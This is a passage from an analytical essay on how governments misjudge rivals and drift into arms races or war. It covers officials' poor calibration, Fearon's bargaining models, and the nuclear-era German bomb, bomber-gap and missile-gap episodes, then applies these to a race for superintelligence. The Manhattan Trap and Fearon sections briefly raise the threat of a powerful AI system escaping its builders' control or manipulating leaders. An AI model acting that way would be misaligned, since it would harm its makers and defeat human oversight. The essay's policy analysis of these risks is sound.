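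This last habit affects the crash-programme calculation, because officials who think a rival arms only for its own reasons will set $R$, the expected harm from provoking it, close to zero. In the earlier example, that lowers the threshold for starting a programme from 24% to 4%. If the rival then responds with its own programme, the officials may conclude that it was racing all along.

Jervis also thought that governments overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, but he warned that correcting this might not serve their interests, because trusting an enemy by mistake may do far more harm than an unnecessary period of tension. A government can have good reason to act cautiously on a low probability without inflating that probability, and if it exaggerates both the chance of a threat and the harm it would do, it counts the same reason for caution twice.

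None of this shows how often misperception changes what states do. *Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy 1983) discussed how hard it is to identify misperceptions and judge their effect. A historian has to show that a belief was false on the evidence available and that the government would have acted differently without it.

### Sixty thousand judgments

Testing officials' judgement directly avoids some of these difficulties. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners and collected 63,130 judgements. The officials were attending military colleges in Canada and the United States, NATO's own college or Norway's intelligence school. Nearly three-quarters were serving military personnel, and the rest were civilians. More than 90% of most classes took part, so the results do not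 come only from keen volunteers.

Each survey had 30 to 40 statements, and officials estimated the chance that each was true. Most were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A few were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

The officials were poorly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave did not match how often the statements were true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time. When they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Officials who answered in words instead were about as poorly calibrated. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time.

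Friedman also gave each official a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. A person who says 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. If 57% of such statements are true, the average score is

$$0.57 \times 0.01 + 0.43 \times 0.81 \approx 0.354$$

The officials' Brier scores, where lower is better, averaged 0.280. Of the officials, 68% did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question, which scores exactly 0.25. Answering 57% every time would have scored about 0.245. Statements the officials rated as more likely were true more often, but they were so overconfident that it cancelled out what they knew.

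The officials also leaned towards false positives, or believing things that were not true. Statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, a gap of 22 percentage points, while the gap for statements they gave a 90% chance was 33 points.

The wording of the questions might have caused this, so Friedman ran an experiment that gave officials opposite versions of the same question. Some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. Leaving ties aside, the average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions, the total averaged 110%, and it was above 100% for 244. Officials tended to overestimate the chance that a claim was true, whichever version they saw.

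A government can encourage this error by the question it asks. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for rockets. Friedman thinks that organising the work around whether Iraq was building nuclear weapons may have made matters worse. Analysts who compared several possible uses for the tubes would have had less reason to fix on one.

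Some of the overconfidence was easy to remove. Friedman randomly assigned 689 officials to read a short explanation that earlier participants had been overconfident, while 643 others went straight to the questions. Those who read it scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for the rest (lower is better), and nearly all of the gain came from making less extreme estimates. This is a good result for a text that took about two minutes to read on average, but the readers still did worse than someone who answers 50% to every question. Each official took only one survey, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement lasted.

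These results count against the view that high stakes teach officials to think well. On one of the surveys, 775 members of the public recruited online were about as overconfident as the officials. The officials should have done clearly better if careers in national security had trained them to judge uncertainty.

But a survey of individuals is much weaker evidence about state decisions. The officials answered from intuition, without files or colleagues to consult, and their answers had no consequences. Friedman acknowledges this, but argues that first impressions affect later analysis and that leaders often act on intuition anyway. Studies of real intelligence work are less damning. He cites David Mandel and Alan Barnes, who checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them underconfident. Formal analysis may therefore remove much of the bias, at least when leaders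 pay attention to it. The survey also did not cover China, whose decisions matter as much as any country's in a technology race.

Poor calibration does not always lead to a wrong decision. Suppose a crash programme is worth starting if the chance that a rival is racing exceeds 24%. Officials who say 90% when they should say 57% will start the programme, as they would have with the correct estimate. But if they say 10% when they should say 32%, they will wrongly wait. Survey averages should not be applied to a particular intelligence estimate, but the example shows that overconfidence can also make a government do too little.

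### Whether groups correct the errors

Governments usually decide in groups, which might correct their members' mistakes. Averaging opinions helps when people err in different directions, because the errors partly cancel out, but it doesn't reduce an error that everyone shares. If ten advisers all say 90% when they should say 57%, their average is still 90%.

Discussion could in principle do better, since one member may spot what the others have missed. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested this in the three large experiments that Yarhi-Milo cited. They looked at three biases that can make people more warlike:

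- reactive devaluation, or thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it
- intentionality bias, or assuming too readily that a harmful act was deliberate
- taking risks to avoid a loss, as when someone prefers an even chance of losing 120 to a certain loss of 50

Some groups had a hierarchy and others decided as equals, but neither arrangement significantly reduced the biases. Diversity did not help either, and it made disagreement slightly more likely.

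In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Kertzer applied the findings to Ukraine. He suggested that Putin might take bigger military risks because the invasion had gone worse than he expected, and that group deliberation would probably not restrain him. This is plausible, but results from online volunteers may not apply to the Kremlin, and the Israeli members of parliament whom Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo surveyed answered as individuals, so that survey did not test group deliberation.

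Real advisers can offer information that the others lack, which the experiments leave out. According to Friedman, some studies find that working together reduces bias, particularly when people with different views bring new facts, while others find that like-minded members push each other towards extremes. Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, wrote that scholars still knew little about how individual biases add up in groups, and studied the balance of experience between leaders and advisers as one possible influence. In the Cuban crisis, civilians corrected the Air Force by checking how long it took to move a missile. More discussion among people who had all accepted the word "mobile" would probably not have helped.

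### Gwern's argument from the bomb

In *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen used the history of nuclear weapons to argue that governments will handle advanced AI badly. The essay is partly a response to Muehlhauser's more hopeful view of elites. Its argument has four steps.

1. Nuclear weapons were about as clear a danger as anyone could hope for. The physics was well established, and early, weak bombs had already killed huge numbers of people.
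2. Political leaders still took no meaningful action to prevent the danger.
3. AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) will be a less clear case. It will be harder to understand, its power will be harder to predict, and it will have more civilian uses.
4. So leaders will not take meaningful preventive action on AGI either.

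The claim that leaders did nothing meaningful about nuclear weapons is too strong. The plan for international control of atomic energy failed soon after World War II, but the United States and the Soviet Union later agreed to restrict testing and limit the spread of nuclear weapons. More importantly, nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so a defender of elites could say that they succeeded at what mattered most.

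That reply has some force, but less than it seems to. Suppose careful leaders would run a 0.1% risk of nuclear war each year and careless ones a 1% risk. The chance of getting through 81 years without a nuclear war would be about 92% with careful leaders and 44% with careless ones, so the long peace favours the careful view by only about two to one. It is strong evidence against a risk as high as 5% a year, which would leave less than a 2% chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long.

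There were also close calls. The journal version of *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1969) quotes Kennedy's estimate that the odds of disaster in 1962 were "between 1 out of 3 and even". Nobody can check that figure, and Kennedy may have been no better calibrated than Friedman's officials. But if he was roughly right, the world had at least an even chance of surviving the crisis, so its survival is weak evidence that the leaders handled it well.

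The reply that leaders have refrained from firing nuclear weapons also depends on what makes AGI dangerous, because those leaders still built tens of thousands of the weapons. Their restraint is somewhat reassuring if the main danger is that someone will misuse AGI, but much less so if it is that a powerful system will escape control soon after someone builds it.

Gwern is probably right that AGI is harder to recognise as a danger than nuclear weapons, but as Muehlhauser noted, an AI disaster would harm the people who caused it, whereas a nuclear weapon endangers its owner mainly by provoking others. One failure is also a small sample. Nixon did renounce biological weapons, although that was an easier choice than giving up nuclear weapons would have been.

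The argument is a good reason to doubt that leaders will refrain from building AGI just because experts have warned them. It is weaker evidence that leaders reason badly, because an American or Soviet official in 1946 could have fully understood the dangers of a nuclear arms race and still preferred having the bomb to trusting the other side not to build one.

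## The case that rational states can still produce disaster

Some scholars argue that the situation states are in matters more than how well they reason. If so, two governments could each make the best choice open to them and still end up in an arms race or a war that neither wanted.

### The security dilemma

The security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a reply. The political scientist John Herz used the term in 1950, and *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. A householder can put bars on his windows without threatening his neighbors, but governments have fewer harmless options. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, and any navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a powerful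 fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that German naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. His concern was reasonable, but the British often overlooked how exposed German colonies and trade already were to the British navy.

Jervis compares the problem to two games. In a stag hunt, hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter has reason to leave only if he thinks someone else will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. If they play once, both defect, although both would do better if both cooperated. Reassuring players that others will cooperate can solve a stag hunt, but in a single prisoner's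 dilemma it gives them even more to gain by defecting.

Whether a state holds back depends largely on how badly it would suffer if its rival did not. A starving hunter may take the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. In the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, the two sides disagreed about the harm from losing the race ($L$ in the crash-programme calculation). Opponents thought the country had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain.

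Officials can also make the dilemma look worse than it is. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 on whether to extend a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. In it, the army considered what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did. Building looked like the safer choice because Britain would be much worse off if Russia built alone. But the army left out the option of neither country building. Russia might have refused a deal not to build, but the army had not compared all the alternatives, so this was not simply good reasoning in a bad situation.

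### Why rational states fight

The security dilemma explains arms races better than it explains wars. War is destructive, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting, even if they fear each other. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines what prevents them from reaching one.

Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which would cost each of them $20 and give each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20, or $30, to each side, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if state A would win with probability $p$, and war would cost the two sides $c_A$ and $c_B$ as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share $x$ satisfies

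$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$$

This holds if neither state likes gambling for its own sake and the two can divide the prize freely. Some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide, but Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, since states can usually offer money or concessions on something else. Powell (2006) later argued that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems, described below.

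Fearon does accept that private information, combined with reasons to bluff, can lead rational states to war. If both states in the example are sure they would win, each values war at $80 and no split can satisfy them. They could tell each other what they know about their own strength, but each can gain by exaggerating it to get better terms or hiding it to keep the advantage of surprise, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Costly actions such as mobilising troops are more convincing, because a bluffer might not risk them, but they can also bring on the war.

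In July 1914 Germany secretly backed Austria's plan to crush Serbia. On 18 July the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia, but this had little effect in Berlin. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. Partly as a result, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it was harder for Germany and Austria to back down.

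Fearon also discusses the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. It could not easily share this knowledge, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining the war plan might have ruined it.

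But the Russians do not look very rational by Fearon's own standard. He points out that leaders who know the other side has secrets should be less sure of their own estimates. The Russians were almost certain of beating an army they knew little about, which looks more like misperception. Friedman's survey suggests that this kind of overconfidence is common among officials, and it has the same effect as private information. If both governments in the $100 example put their chance of winning at 90%, each will demand at least $70. A historian may not be able to tell whether overconfidence or private information made the negotiations fail.

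### Commitment problems

In a commitment problem, a bargain fails because one side would have no reason to keep it after becoming stronger. This can cause a war even when each government knows everything about the other, so it is the clearest case of a disaster without bad reasoning.

The following example simplifies Fearon's model to two periods. A rising state and a declining state divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. If they fight today, the winner takes both prizes. The rising state has a 0.4 chance of winning a war today, and war reduces the declining state's payoff by 0.1. If they keep the peace today, the rising state can offer at most all of today's prize. Tomorrow it will concede only what the declining state could get by fighting then.

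| Value to the declining state | Rising state's chance tomorrow is 0.9 | Rising state's chance tomorrow is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| War today | 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 | 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 |
| Peace, today's share | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Peace, tomorrow's share | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Peace, total | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Choice | War | Peace |

The declining state fights if the rising state's chance tomorrow will be above 0.8.

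Both states would gain from a better deal. If war also costs the rising state 0.1, fighting today is worth 2 × 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.7, to it. Suppose the rising state gave up all of today's prize and promised 0.15 of tomorrow's. The declining state would get 1.15 and the rising state 0.85, so both would do better than in a war. But tomorrow the rising state would have no reason to keep its promise, because its rival could gain nothing by fighting. The declining state foresees this, so it attacks today.

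In Fearon's full model the periods go on for ever, and the declining state attacks if

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c_B(1-\delta)^2$$

where $p_1$ is the rising state's chance of winning now, $p_2$ its chance from the next period on, $c_B$ the cost of war to the declining state, and $\delta$ how much a state values the next period compared with this one. When states care a lot about the future, a small shift is enough. If $\delta$ is 0.9, a rise from 0.4 to 0.5 leads to war even if the war costs the declining state nearly five times one period's prize. One generous period cannot make up for a permanently weaker position.

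In this model, a declining state may attack because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Fearon interprets the 1991 war over Kuwait this way. Iraq was not going to invade the United States, but control of the Gulf's oil would have given it great bargaining power. A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength, as European powers did when they compensated one another for territorial gains.

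A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. If attacking first raises a state's chance of winning from 40% to 70%, and the two sides' combined losses from fighting equal only 20% of the prize's value, one of them will be tempted to attack whatever they agree. Fearon doubts that this alone caused the war of 1914, since the European powers had already lived in peace with the same weapons. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle.

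Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgment that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, as evidence that preventive motives matter. But a list of wars leaves out the shifts in power that passed peacefully. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly. The theory can explain this if American leaders thought a war would cost too much, or if they did not expect a Soviet bomb so soon. In the two-period example, a cost of war above 0.2 preserves peace even when the rising state's chance of winning will be 0.9.

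### The Manhattan Trap

Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, might create severe versions of both these problems. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellites can show how big a rival's data centres are but not what software runs in them. If superintelligence let one country overpower all the others, nobody could hold it to its earlier promises. Its rivals might therefore attack before it built superintelligence, even if they would happily have accepted a share of the benefits.

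*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses similar reasoning against the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence. That argument assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that the same assumptions also make a race extremely dangerous.

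They describe three dangers. First, a rival facing permanent military inferiority might attack the project, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. Second, if the project survived, its builders could lose control of the system. Gaining an advantage over every other military and AI system probably requires very fast progress, which would leave little time to learn how to control the system. An uncontrolled system that strong would threaten its makers too. Third, if the builders kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, which could end democracy in the country that won.

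Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of attack.

- Rivals may not have noticed what superintelligence would mean. But then, they say, there is nobody to race against.
- The leader may hide its progress. This is unlikely, because a large project uses a lot of electricity and many chips and researchers, and even the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, leaked to the Soviet Union.
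- Rivals may think they can win. But in such a close race nobody could afford to slow down for safety.

The answer to the first possibility is incomplete. A government might race because it expects its rival to notice later, or because it wants to dominate others as well as protect itself. The argument doesn't cover the second motive because it assumes that states seek security above all.

They conclude that states face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these figures, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so verification would not have to be perfect. Fearon's 1995 paper offers some support, since he thought two states should easily solve a stag hunt by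 talking. Jervis was less hopeful, because governments change and cannot bind their successors.

The crux is how much a government thinks it would gain by racing alone. If that is worth $T$, and the other payoffs stay the same, it should hold back only if the chance that its rival does so exceeds

$$\frac{1}{11 - T}$$

The threshold rises from 11% when $T$ is 2 to 50% when $T$ is 9. If $T$ is above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and the government races however much it trusts its rival. The danger of losing control or provoking a war lowers $T$ only if leaders believe in it. A president who is confident that American engineers can control the system, and that China will not dare to attack, may well put $T$ above 10.

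In Katzke and Futerman's example of how this could happen, a United States that saw a 10% risk of losing control would still build superintelligence if it thought there was a 20% chance that China would otherwise do so. They use this to show why the chance of a rival's restraint matters, and a credible agreement would lower that 20%. They think cheating would be visible because a project currently needs huge data centres, but they acknowledge that more efficient algorithms could make cheating harder to detect.

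### Does a race make war more likely?

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers that give conflicting answers to this question. The research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers, and Fearon wrote one of them.

Fearon (2025) rejects the assumption of a decisive advantage. A state with nuclear weapons is safe from invasion as long as some of them can survive an attack and reach the attacker's cities. He thinks AGI, in which he includes superintelligence, probably cannot change this. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. A perfect missile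 defence would be no easier, since the other side could add decoys or smuggle in bombs. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

On this view, getting AGI first would not produce the sudden shift in power that makes preventive war attractive, so there is little reason for an all-out race or an attack on a rival's laboratories. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological weapons or spread propaganda. He admits that states whose deterrent was weakened might respond with costly and dangerous new nuclear deployments. He also has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he thinks such an ability is far-fetched. His argument is strongest against the idea that a new technology would make nuclear war safe to start. It is weaker for disputes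 over territory that matters less to one side, since he accepts that early users of AGI might win some of those.

Kreps argued that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states do not know what their rivals can do. In Kreps's view, faster and reasonably open development would leave them less time to guess, and AGI might then help governments model crises and foresee how others would react. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away and that key governments could follow progress through published tests and the amount of computing power in use. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. He thought the speed of development would itself lead companies and states to cut corners on safety.

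Openness would help with the problem of private information, but not necessarily with the commitment problem. In the two-period example, the states hide nothing from each other and still fight. A faster shift in power can also make the commitment problem worse. Suppose the states divide three prizes instead of two, and the rising state's chance of winning a war goes from 0.4 to 0.9. If it reaches 0.9 in the second period, war today is worth 0.6 more to the declining state than peace. If it reaches 0.65 in the second period and 0.9 only in the third, war today is worth 0.1 more. Kreps may be right that long uncertainty is dangerous, but a fast and visible race could give the state that is behind a clear reason to attack.

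### Whether states would see the shift coming

Preventive war requires a government to foresee a large shift in power and trust that judgement enough to risk a war. Readers who replied to Delaney doubted that governments would do this with AI. One thought a decisive advantage so hard to achieve that rivals would be sceptical of the idea. Another expected even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses emerging gradually, as they did with computers. Delaney gave a country building superintelligence alone a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, while the first reader gave it less than 10%. Both figures are mostly judgement, but if well-informed people can disagree this much, governments can too.

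Governments that see the shift may still prefer something other than war. In the RAND collection, the political scientist Karl Mueller notes that China's leaders might let the Americans get to AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. They would want spies in American laboratories, and attacking those laboratories would get in the way of copying their work. This is also a reason to doubt that a rational government would react to a rival's AI project in only one way, such as the sabotage that MAIM predicts.

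A government that overlooks the danger will not start a preventive war, but it will also see no need for an agreement on mutual restraint. Leaders can also overestimate the danger. As Mueller stresses, they act on what they believe a technology can do, so fear of a decisive AI weapon could lead to an attack even if Fearon is right that nobody can build one. The Americans who feared a missile gap with the Soviet Union in the late 1950s were reacting to a Soviet lead that did not exist.

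## Whether governments have read their rivals' programmes correctly

A government that starts a crash programme out of fear is assuming that its rival is racing too. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, argues that some of the cleverest people of their time twice made this assumption wrongly. Atomic scientists feared a German bomb that Germany had decided not to build, and American officials in the late 1950s feared a Soviet missile force that hardly existed. He also briefly discusses an earlier American scare over Soviet bombers and the Soviet Union's secret germ-weapons programme. Belfield wrote the essay as a warning to people who work on AI, and drew mainly on a history by Richard Rhodes and a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND. Declassified estimates support much of the essay but contradict some important details.

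### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the atom, in December 1938. The next summer the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter for Albert Einstein to send to President Franklin Roosevelt. In it he warned of German research on nuclear weapons and urged an American effort to counter it. According to *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, Szilard wanted Einstein's name on the letter partly because Roosevelt knew of Einstein. Roosevelt did not approve a serious programme until October 1941, after British scientists had pressed for one and promised to share their results.

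Germany considered a full atomic bomb programme in June 1942 and decided against it. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists who advised him thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other arms production needed the materials and workers. The decision looks sound. The Americans had far more resources and still took almost four years from Roosevelt's approval to the first test in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, claims that the physicist Werner Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him. That is hard to believe, because Heisenberg's team never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

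The Americans were therefore racing against nobody from mid-1942, but the threshold calculation suggests that starting was still sensible. The project's cost peaked at 0.4% of American GDP in one year, so the calculation assumes a total of 1% of a year's GDP. It also assumes that a German monopoly on the bomb would have done harm worth one year's GDP, which is surely too low, and that an American bomb would have cut the chance of that harm by 50 percentage points. Germany was already an enemy, so provoking it hardly mattered. On these assumptions, the project was worthwhile if the chance of a German programme was above 1/(0.5 × 100), or 2%. If the American bomb had cut the chance of harm by only 10 points, the threshold would be 10%. In 1941, 10% would have looked like a low estimate of the chance of a German programme, because fission had been discovered in Germany and Heisenberg was still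 there.

By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found no German bomb project that posed a threat. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, heard this from a British colleague and left. Belfield says Rotblat was the only scientist to do so.

The others may not have been committing the sunk cost fallacy, because most of the money had been spent by then and only the remaining cost matters in deciding whether to finish. If a tenth was left to spend, the threshold fell from 2% to 0.2%. But finishing the bomb could also provoke a post-war race with the Soviet Union. If the expected harm from that was worth even 5% of a year's GDP, the threshold rose to about 10%, far above any reasonable estimate of the German danger in 1944. Szilard and about 70 other scientists warned of such a race in a July 1945 petition, but it never reached President Truman.

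The bomb project did well on the five questions at first, but badly later. It had a clear aim, and British work had given good evidence that a bomb was possible, though American officials knew little about what Germany was doing. Secrecy limited dissent. When the German threat disappeared, officials turned to using the bomb against Japan. That may have been a good reason to continue, but it was a new aim, and they did not properly compare it with the alternatives.

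### The bomber gap

On 13 July 1955 American air attachés watched 28 Bisons, a new Soviet long-range bomber, fly past at a Moscow air show. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they had shown, and made further assumptions about the factory's floor space, its shifts and how quickly production would speed up. In their joint National Intelligence Estimate of 1956, the American intelligence agencies predicted that within four or five years the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells this story in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap.

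CIA economists found the mistake by studying the serial numbers on the bombers' tails. In the attachés' photographs, these ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29, so the factory was probably building Bisons in batches of five rather than the ten the Air Force had assumed. This halved the production estimate and also cast doubt on the assumptions about shifts and floor space. The Air Force objected that the sample was too small to prove anything, which was fair at the time.

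According to Belfield, the Soviets had about 30 Bison bombers in 1956 and built only 93 in total. He says that design flaws kept the planes from reaching the continental United States, and that the American bomber fleet grew to more than 2,500 in response. The scare explains only part of that growth, because the Air Force had ordered many of those bombers during the Korean War, before the air show.

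Kaplan thinks the underlying error was about Soviet aims. American analysts believed that Moscow wanted to destroy a long list of targets in the United States, which would take about 500 bombers, so they found evidence for that number convincing. Jervis described this habit of fitting new evidence to an existing belief. Army intelligence and the CIA's economists dissented, but the Army was also competing with the Air Force for money. The agencies gave up the bomber forecast only after the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile, and then transferred the same fear to missiles.

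### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on 4 October. On 7 November the Gaither committee, which President Dwight Eisenhower had asked to study civil defence, warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy America's bombers at their bases. It recommended raising the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. Five days later American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it ran a crash programme. At the time, the United States expected to have 65 in 1961.

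Kaplan writes that the forecast had no solid evidence behind it and that the Air Force had essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number. Bird and Bird, both former CIA analysts, call the estimates erroneous but reasonable. They have a point about 1957, when the Soviets had a working missile, American tests were failing, and nobody could see most of the Soviet Union.

Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs. The CIA accepted this as fact in a paper that June, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975). Khrushchev was bluffing. The first Soviet ICBM was huge, needed massive launching facilities and used a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long, so Soviet leaders decided to deploy very few and develop a smaller missile instead.

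Some evidence against the forecast was available well before the satellites were. A panel of outside experts had expected the Soviets to carry out 30 to 40 ICBM tests by July 1959, but by late August there had been only 25. The panel concluded that the programme was deliberate and not a crash effort. The agencies accepted this in their February 1960 estimate, but still forecast 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961, when the true number was four.

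The small number of Soviet missiles was a real surprise, but it emerged in stages. Belfield, following Ellsberg, says that a new estimate revealed the four missiles in June 1961, but the June estimate gave a range of 50 to 100 launchers, and its drafters said they could not be certain even of the present number. The agencies cut the range to 10 to 25 on 21 September, in an estimate that the State Department has published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The limit of four launchers for the first Soviet ICBM appears in a 1963 estimate, also published by the State Department.

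In the earlier worked example, a programme that might provoke the rival was worth starting if the chance of a race was above 24%, provided the programme cut the chance of losing by 50 percentage points. If it cut that chance by only 25 points, the threshold was 48%. The higher threshold may be more realistic for ICBMs, because keeping bombers on alert and putting missiles in submarines would have removed some of the same danger. In late 1957 an official could reasonably have put the chance of a large Soviet build-up at 50%, enough to justify a crash programme under either threshold, though only just under the higher one. By February 1960, with a slow Soviet test programme and no launch sites found outside the test range, 30% might have been fair, and whether a crash programme was justified depended on how much of the danger the alternatives would have removed. By late September 1961, even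 10% would have been a high estimate of the chance that the Soviets would soon have a disarming force. These probabilities are only illustrative, but they suggest that the early alarm was more defensible than its later persistence.

### What the satellites were worth

The first successful American spy satellite flew in August 1960. According to Bird and Bird, it returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. Better photographs that summer showed that many suspected missile sites were not missile sites, and that others were still under construction.

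Forecasts changed sharply as a result. The table gives predictions of the number of Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1963, taken from Parkinson and Potter, the September 1961 estimate and a CIA paper, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Date of forecast | CIA or majority view | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 400 | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 550 |
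| September 1961 | 75–125 | same as majority | 250 |
| Actual number, mid-1963 | 91 | 91 | 91 |

In 13 months the midpoint of the main forecast fell by three-quarters, and the last range included the true figure. The photographs did not settle everything, because showing that there was no large missile force meant looking at every place that might hide one. In September 1961 the agencies thought they had good coverage of just over half of the most likely areas. They allowed for sites they might have missed, so they estimated 10 to 25 launchers rather than four.

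The same calculation can give a rough value for this kind of information. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rival is racing. A programme has a direct cost of 2, adds expected harm of 10 through provocation, and prevents expected harm of 50 if the rival is racing. Starting it without better information gives an expected gain of 0.5 × 50 − 12, or 13. A government that could first find out whether the rival was racing would start the programme only if it was, for an expected gain of 0.5 × (50 − 12), or 19. Perfect information is therefore worth 6, three times the programme's direct cost, but only if it comes in time and the government is willing to stop.

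Spying on a rival's programme can also provoke the rival. Eisenhower suspended U-2 flights for 16 months at the height of the missile gap controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. After he resumed them, the Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960 that had been sent to photograph two suspected missile complexes.

Several people had reasons to prefer the larger estimates. A big Soviet missile force justified a big American one, and the Air Force would get most of the money. The Air Force kept a long list of suspected Soviet launch sites largely to itself until CIA director Allen Dulles ordered the agencies to re-examine the evidence together. Analysts then checked about 95 places and could confirm only the known test range as a launch site. In August 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM, told Dulles that the CIA director's own staff were hiding Soviet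 missile tests from him. Lanphier had come with Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force who was preparing to run for president and was attacking Eisenhower over defence.

As late as September 1961, the head of Air Force intelligence estimated that the Soviets had about 50 launchers. One of his reasons was that Moscow's aggressive foreign policy implied a substantial missile force. This was a poor argument, because a government that is bluffing will also act aggressively.

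The Army and Navy came closest to the truth, but not necessarily because they reasoned better. They competed with the Air Force for money and had their own reasons to prefer a low estimate of the Soviet missile force. An outsider would have done better to ask each service for its evidence than to trust the one that sounded calmest.

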